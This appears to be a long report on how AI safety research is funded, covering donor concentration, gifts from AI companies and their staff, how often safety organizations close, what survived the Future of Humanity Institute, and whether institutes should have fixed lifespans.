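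Other funders also steer the work they support. Tallinn publishes a list of priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including legal liability for AI developers and ways to switch dangerous systems off. Applicants can read this list and decide whether to apply, but limits on tone are harder to interpret. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements. The company that runs its grant rounds rules out encouraging violence, a limit few people would object to. It also says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Applicants can't tell in advance how harshly they can criticize an AI company before the criticism counts as coarsening debate, so they will probably be milder than the rule requires.

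### Open Philanthropy's defence

Open Philanthropy responded to these worries in October 2025, a month before it changed its name. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of the money and said that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that Zhang's fund had supported some of that research in the meantime.

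To address the problem, the funder said it was advising more than 20 other donors and had occasionally matched other donors' gifts to encourage grantees to find new supporters. It said it usually helped these donors give independently rather than pooling their money. Part of the reason was political, since a conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative donors and a European group from European ones.

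Twenty donors who take advice from the same staff will tend to make the same mistakes. How much this matters depends on why a project lacks money. If Open Philanthropy's staff admire a group that Good Ventures finds politically awkward, an outside donor who follows the staff's advice will fund it. Open Philanthropy claims that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If that is even roughly right, Good Ventures' limits exclude grants much better than its marginal ones, and the advice is valuable. But when the staff are unimpressed, as they presumably were by the Center for AI Policy, the donors they advise are unlikely to give either. The field needs funders with separate staff for those cases. Open Philanthropy named two, Longview and Zhang's fund, and said it was glad to have them.

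In October 2026 the foundation addressed a different worry, that its grants for AI policy might be meant to protect its investments. It said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a health charity.

A large funder can also do things that many small ones can't. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for him to start an institute. It has given $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, who had just left the British government's institute. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Directors with grants like these can hire people and buy computing time without worrying that the money will run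 out within months.

But an organization that grows on such a grant will find the money very hard to replace. Redwood will receive about as much each year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees combined in 2025. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. A few other donors could perhaps have supported Epoch at its 2025 size, but if Coefficient does not renew in 2029, they would have to support the larger organization. Coefficient says it encourages strong grantees to bring it bigger plans, so the growth is partly its own idea. This encouragement is also the most direct kind of steering in the field, though few grantees will complain about it.

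### FAR.AI's five funders

FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems and runs conferences, has done more than most to diversify its funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments it received during 2025. The main supporters are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an association of leading AI companies. FAR.AI says that having several funders will help it stay independent and withstand changes in funders' priorities.

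The announcement lists five funders but not how much each gave. If they gave equal amounts, FAR.AI's funding concentration, measured as the sum of the squared shares, would be 0.20. If Coefficient gave 80% and the others 5% each, it would be 0.65, and the announcement would list the same five names. The total may include a two-year, $6.65 million grant for events and outreach, which is recorded in Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025). FAR.AI can't move that money to its laboratory if a research grant falls through.

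Two of FAR.AI's five funders also have links to a third, Coefficient. Coefficient has supported the Georgetown center, and Moskovitz now pays for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, although Tallinn was its only funder in 2025. The AI Safety Fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down, so FAR.AI may need to replace it soon.

Even so, its position is much better than that of a charity with one donor, because it has already persuaded several sets of evaluators. Its growth is a new risk, because it planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and will have to raise about twice as much to keep everyone when the present grants end. It will also have to manage several funders' deadlines and conditions, which takes administrators, and few donors are eager to pay for them.

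### Money from AI companies

AI companies have begun to fund outside research on AI's dangers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI argues that independent researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, especially since today's main methods may stop working on more advanced systems.

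The arrangement protects researchers fairly well from the donor. The British institute had already chosen its selection process and obtained expert reviews of many proposals. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are chosen and only lets the fund support more good projects in the current round. Researchers who receive grants do not have to speak to anyone at OpenAI.

OpenAI could still regain influence when its gift is up for renewal. Its gift is worth about £5.6 million, a fifth of a fund of just over £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have also contributed. If the projects produced several embarrassing papers about OpenAI's models, the company could decline to give again without complaining to anyone, and the institute would have to find the money elsewhere or make fewer grants.

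Company money may also stop. Leading AI companies announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 as an initiative of more than $10 million, and its administrator closed in 2025. In October 2026, Nvidia promised to provide computing power, which it values at $250 million, over five years for safety and security research in Britain. Researchers badly need computing power, but they can't use it to pay salaries, so the groups that benefit most will be those that already have another donor.

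The OpenAI Foundation's funding could become much more important than any of these gifts. Manifund expects the foundation to be the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026. In August the foundation described its team for this work as "still small", and safety researchers have no way to apply for its money. Groups that come to rely on it will depend on the value of its OpenAI shares. This dependence will be awkward for anyone whose research supports slowing OpenAI down, particularly since the foundation's board overlaps with the company's.

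### Donations from AI company staff

There seems to be no reliable public total of what AI company employees give to safety research. Coefficient is planning for what it calls a potential wave of new philanthropic money, though it says the amount and timing are unclear. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious potential donors, since both companies have filed to go public.

Charities should be careful about spending money from new donors before it arrives. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, listed the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund among the new donors starting to make larger grants, and predicted that they would fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. The fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this doesn't seem to have happened and that the fund's website no longer mentions the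 promise. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) found that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

If the employees do give, their donations will make charities' incomes look more diverse than they are. Suppose 100 donors each provide 1% of a charity's budget, so its funding concentration is only 0.01. If all 100 work for the same company and hold most of their wealth in its shares, a fall in the share price could make them all cut back in the same month, leaving the charity as exposed as if it had one funder. FTX's grantees lost funding in a similar way when the company collapsed.

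The donors may also hold similar opinions. Many of them understand the technology better than a foundation's staff do, and some are frightened by what they have seen at work. But they probably believe their employer is one of the more responsible ones, or they would have left. A charity that wanted to campaign against that company's next model would be asking its donors to pay for something that threatens their colleagues' work and their own savings.

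The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, avoids the problem by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. It has well over a dozen donors and says none dominates. It plans to reach about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can apparently grow large under this rule. The whole field probably couldn't follow it without losing a lot of money. AI company employees who want to donate could reduce some of the risk by selling shares early and putting the cash into a fund someone else controls. Charities then wouldn't have to watch the share price, although they might still worry about what the donors' colleagues would think.

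## How often do safety organizations close, and what survives them?

The best public list of AI safety organizations implies that about 1% of them close each year. Including some closures it omits raises the figure closer to 3%. Both are far below the rate for new businesses, but the true rate is probably higher because people who compile such lists mostly find organizations that still exist. The Future of Humanity Institute's history suggests that people and ideas survive a closure fairly well, while a shared way of working and half-finished projects are often lost.

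### A rough closure rate

In September 2025, a researcher surveying the field published two tables of organizations. The first has 70 entries for technical research, with a founding year for each and a closing year for three. One organization appears twice, so the table covers 69 organizations.

A closure rate has to account for how long each organization has existed, because older organizations have had more time to close. An organization that opened in 2021 and was still running in 2025 had operated for about four years, while the Future of Humanity Institute operated for 19. Together, the 69 organizations had operated for about 277 years. Three of them closed, which is a rate of 1.1% a year.

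Of the three, only the Future of Humanity Institute clearly closed. MIRI changed its agenda, which the researcher recorded as one technical organization ending and one advocacy organization starting in 2024. Another directory still listed the third, the NYU Alignment Research Group, as active in March 2026.

The second table covers 45 policy and advocacy organizations and has no column for closing years. It omits the Center for AI Policy, which had closed a few months earlier. Arkose and the Global Priorities Institute, which also closed in 2025, are in neither table. Together, the two tables contain 99 different organizations that were open at the start of 2025. Adding the three missing ones brings the total to 102, and at least three of these closed that year.

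| What is counted | Closures | Out of | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every closing year in the technical table | 3 | 277 organization-years | 1.1% |
| The same, with MIRI counted as still open | 2 | 278 organization-years | 0.7% |
| The technical table, 2024 only | 3 | 49 organizations | 6% |
| Both tables plus three known closures, 2025 only | 3 | 102 organizations | 3% |

The last figure is probably the most useful, because it covers a recent year whose closures people still remember. But it could be too high, because the only missing organizations it adds to the survey are ones that closed. Readers pointed out that the survey had also missed many active ones, including several Chinese groups and perhaps dozens of others.

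Other directories don't improve the count much. The forum post *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a redesigned map of the field with a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, but didn't give the number of projects in it. Rice's *AI Watch* tracked 155 organizations until June 2024 by recording who worked at each one. This is useful for following people, but its summary tables give no closing dates for organizations.

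### Businesses, charities and university centres

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new private-sector establishments survive five years, which is equivalent to losing about 13% a year. At that rate, the technical table would contain about 36 closures instead of three.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. If closures are independent of one another, three in 277 organization-years is consistent with a true annual rate of about 0.2% to 3.2%, but not with the 13% rate for businesses. The table could still be badly incomplete. If the typical missing group lasted two years before closing, the table would have to omit about 45 of them for safety organizations to be closing as often as businesses. That many omissions seems unlikely, but half as many would not be very surprising.

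There are other reasons to expect a low closure rate. Forty-four of the 69 organizations opened in 2022 or later, and many may still have been funded by a founding grant or its first renewal. Donors were also giving much more each year. The rate could be much higher in a count made after a bad year for donors.

The table also includes entries that can hardly close. At least a dozen are research groups led by one professor, two are individuals, and others are safety teams inside large companies. A professor whose grant runs out takes fewer students but keeps the job. David Krueger's group moved from Cambridge to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and nobody had to count the move as a closure.

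Charities are a closer comparison for safety organizations than shops and restaurants. They probably close less often than businesses, perhaps at a few per cent a year, which would make the closure rate of safety organizations fairly ordinary. But official registers are poor evidence of closure rates because they can list defunct organizations as active. In 2011 the IRS revoked the tax-exempt status of about 275,000 nonprofits that had filed nothing for three years, and it believed most had already closed.

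There seems to be no standard survival rate for university research centres. The six institutes compared earlier, at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, have spent a combined total of about 64 years inside universities, with two known closures. That is also about 3% a year, but the comparison started from an institute chosen because it had closed, which makes closures look more common than they are.

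### Closures that nobody records

The 2025 survey used web searches, some of them run with an AI research tool, and estimated each organization's staff from its website. This method would almost never find a three-person group whose grant ended in 2019 and whose domain name has since lapsed. The technical table lists no closures before 2024, although people had been starting such groups for more than twenty years. It is much more likely that earlier failures left no trace than that there were none.

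Closures also take a long time to appear in directories. In March 2026, the map with the graveyard still described Ought as a working research lab, more than two years after Ought had sold its main product to a company and nearly stopped operating. The map also listed AI Safety Support, but noted that the charity now mainly hosted a list of resources.

Ought is also hard to classify because most of its staff kept improving the same tool, Elicit, under a new owner. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, a discussion of an attempt to map the field in spring 2026, one contributor expected Ought's donors to be pleased that Elicit exists because it helps scientists do better work. Donors who mainly wanted research on supervising AI might disagree.

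A change of purpose is even easier to miss than a closure. The technical table lists OpenAI as a single organization that has worked on safety since 2016, with an estimated 15 people. The entry doesn't show that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. If OpenAI stopped all safety research but kept a safety page on its website, a future survey might still count it.

Accounts of what became of the Future of Humanity Institute's staff are probably too positive. Most of what is known about the institute's closure comes from people who later had the time and standing to write about it or talk to a journalist, and those people tend to have done well. A junior researcher who left the field in 2022 because the institute could not extend a contract is less likely to have been interviewed.

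### Where the institute's people and ideas went

Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute are easy to find. Rice lists 199 people with positions at more than one organization connected with AI safety, and 38 of them had held one at the institute, though some of these positions were probably brief or honorary.

Several of the institute's researchers did influential work elsewhere. Ough reports that Jan Leike, after a period at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Owain Evans worked with two of the institute's research scholars on a test of models' truthfulness that major developers still use. Katja Grace and others began a project at the institute that became AI Impacts, which surveys experts about the future of AI. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to build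 safe AI, Toby Ord went to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

The institute's ideas survived with even less help. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several groups can each take a risky step without the others' consent. Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish. A biologist or a civil servant can use that argument without knowing where it came from. The institute also helped develop the ideas of "information hazards", harms that come from spreading true information, and "existential hope", the possibility that the future will turn out far better than expected.

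The institute also started or helped start other organizations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and both Cambridge centres. The group blog *Overcoming Bias*, which it helped start in 2006, led to the forum LessWrong. One of its programmes developed a new method for estimating which jobs machines could take over, which grew into an Oxford programme on the future of work. Sandberg says the institute had great "fitness" in the biological sense because it left so many descendants.

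He adds that many of the descendants have different goals, which weakens the claim that the institute survives through them. Tamay Besiroglu, for example, whom Rice lists at both the institute and Epoch, later co-founded a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Leike's training method made language models better behaved but also much easier to sell.

Nearly all these organizations and ideas appeared while the institute was open and growing, so they are evidence of what it achieved. They don't show that little was lost by closing it. By 2024 it had been unable to recruit freely for more than three years, and nobody knows what concepts the researchers it couldn't hire would have developed.

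### What a closure destroys

Former staff most often miss the institute's way of working. Researchers from different disciplines argued about whatever seemed important, at lunch or around a whiteboard, and held very few planning meetings. Sandberg often didn't reach his office in the morning because somebody drew him into a conversation. A colleague he quotes thinks an administrator who tried to recreate the institute by copying its structure would produce a "cargo cult", because the institute depended on having the right people and culture.

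The same colleague says that this culture has partly spread to other groups. It had weakened before the closure because the pandemic sent everyone home, the institute moved to a building without its famous whiteboards, and senior staff came in less often. The freeze had also damaged it, and leaving Oxford earlier might have saved it.

Unfinished projects survive best when one person can continue them. Sandberg had been leading a programme on the physical limits of what civilizations can achieve, and he continued the work after he left, as a very long book. The institute's epidemic forecasting project had reached 10,000 users a day in 2020, but its planned expansion was too big for one researcher to carry on alone.

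Records can be lost when an organization closes. On the day the institute closed, its website became a single page with a four-paragraph statement. For the institute's announcements and lists of goals, Sandberg's final report often cites copies kept by the Internet Archive, a charity that saves old web pages. Several of these copies date from 7 April 2024, nine days before the institute closed. If nobody archives a smaller organization's work, its negative results could be lost as well, and another group might spend two years repeating an experiment that had already failed.

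The closure probably hurt the administrators most. Nick Bostrom recalls that Carrick Flynn arrived with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks, and that another administrator spent weekends clearing his in-tray. A researcher who leaves a closed institute still has published papers, but an administrator who spent five years getting contracts approved has little to show a new employer except the institute's reputation and a reference from somebody who worked there.

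Flynn's account of lasting harm to his colleagues' health, families and careers is important, but it is a poor argument against closing, because most of the harm came from keeping the institute running under conditions its staff could not change. An orderly closure in 2019 or 2020, which Bostrom later wished he had chosen, might have spared the staff some of that harm.

Restarting is difficult even if money appears later because people who aren't paid tend to quit and move on, according to a commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. Other organizations don't always take over the work, either. One reader of *Arkose is closing* knew of nobody else who did what Arkose had done for experienced machine-learning researchers. The staff can at least look for work elsewhere in a growing field. According to the 2025 survey, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in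 2022.

### Should an institute have a time limit?

Sandberg was sad to see the institute end and thinks it could have achieved far more, but he took some comfort that it "did not live past its time". He writes that organizations can lose their mission and go on using money and people that something newer could put to better use. This is close to Merton's goal displacement, with survival replacing the original mission.

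One remedy would be to agree at the start that an institute will close after a fixed term, such as 20 years. The main advantage is that nobody has to prove that the institute is no longer useful. Its staff are badly placed to judge because their salaries depend on the answer, and its donors may not want to admit that they have been paying for nothing. Young researchers would also know not to plan a whole career around one employer.

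A 20-year limit on an organization's life would have closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2025, a year after it actually closed. MIRI would have had to close in 2020, just when its leaders decided that their main research had failed, but before it began campaigning for a halt to AI development. For anyone who values that campaign, losing it would be a drawback of the rule. But Yudkowsky and Soares would probably have founded a new organization to run it, so the rule would have changed little besides the organization's name and finances.

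Limiting an institute's lifespan also wastes working time. Suppose a new institute works at half strength for its first four years, while it finds staff and donors, and for its last two, while its staff look for other jobs. It loses the equivalent of three full years, which is 15% of a 20-year life and 30% of a 10-year one. The limit is worthwhile only if older institutes waste more than this and somebody starts a replacement.

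A new institute may not replace one that closes. Sandberg calls it most surprising that his institute ever started, which happened because one rich man took an interest in its subject. Money is much easier to find in 2026 than it was in 2005, but founders who can assemble an unusual group of people and keep it together are still rare. A rule that closes their institutes would make them build such a group again, which is the hardest part.

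Some work also takes longer than a short limit would allow. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009 and published it in 2014. The institute held a workshop on copying human brains into computers in 2007, and many of the same people returned for a second one in 2023. Sandberg himself says one of the most important lessons of the institute's success was to take a long view and keep going. That lesson fits a 20-year limit reasonably well, but not one of five or ten years. Even a 20-year institute could not responsibly take on a new doctoral student in its last three or four years.

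A fixed limit on an institute's lifespan might not change much. If 3% of institutes close each year, 46% will be gone within 20 years without any rule. The other 54% include those that have stagnated but also those that have done best. A better rule might be a review by outsiders every seven years or so, with the institute closing unless the reviewers can name important work that it is better placed to do than a new institute would be. The reviewers could still be too kind, because telling friends that their institute should close is unpleasant.

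The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants and did no research of its own, closed by choice. *Closing the LTFF* explains that few others were making grants for AI safety when the fund began in 2017, and that new grantmakers had since entered the field. Because the fund closed before its money ran out, its managers could keep control of up to three-quarters of what remained, to give away mainly through a shared grant round, and pass the rest to a successor fund.
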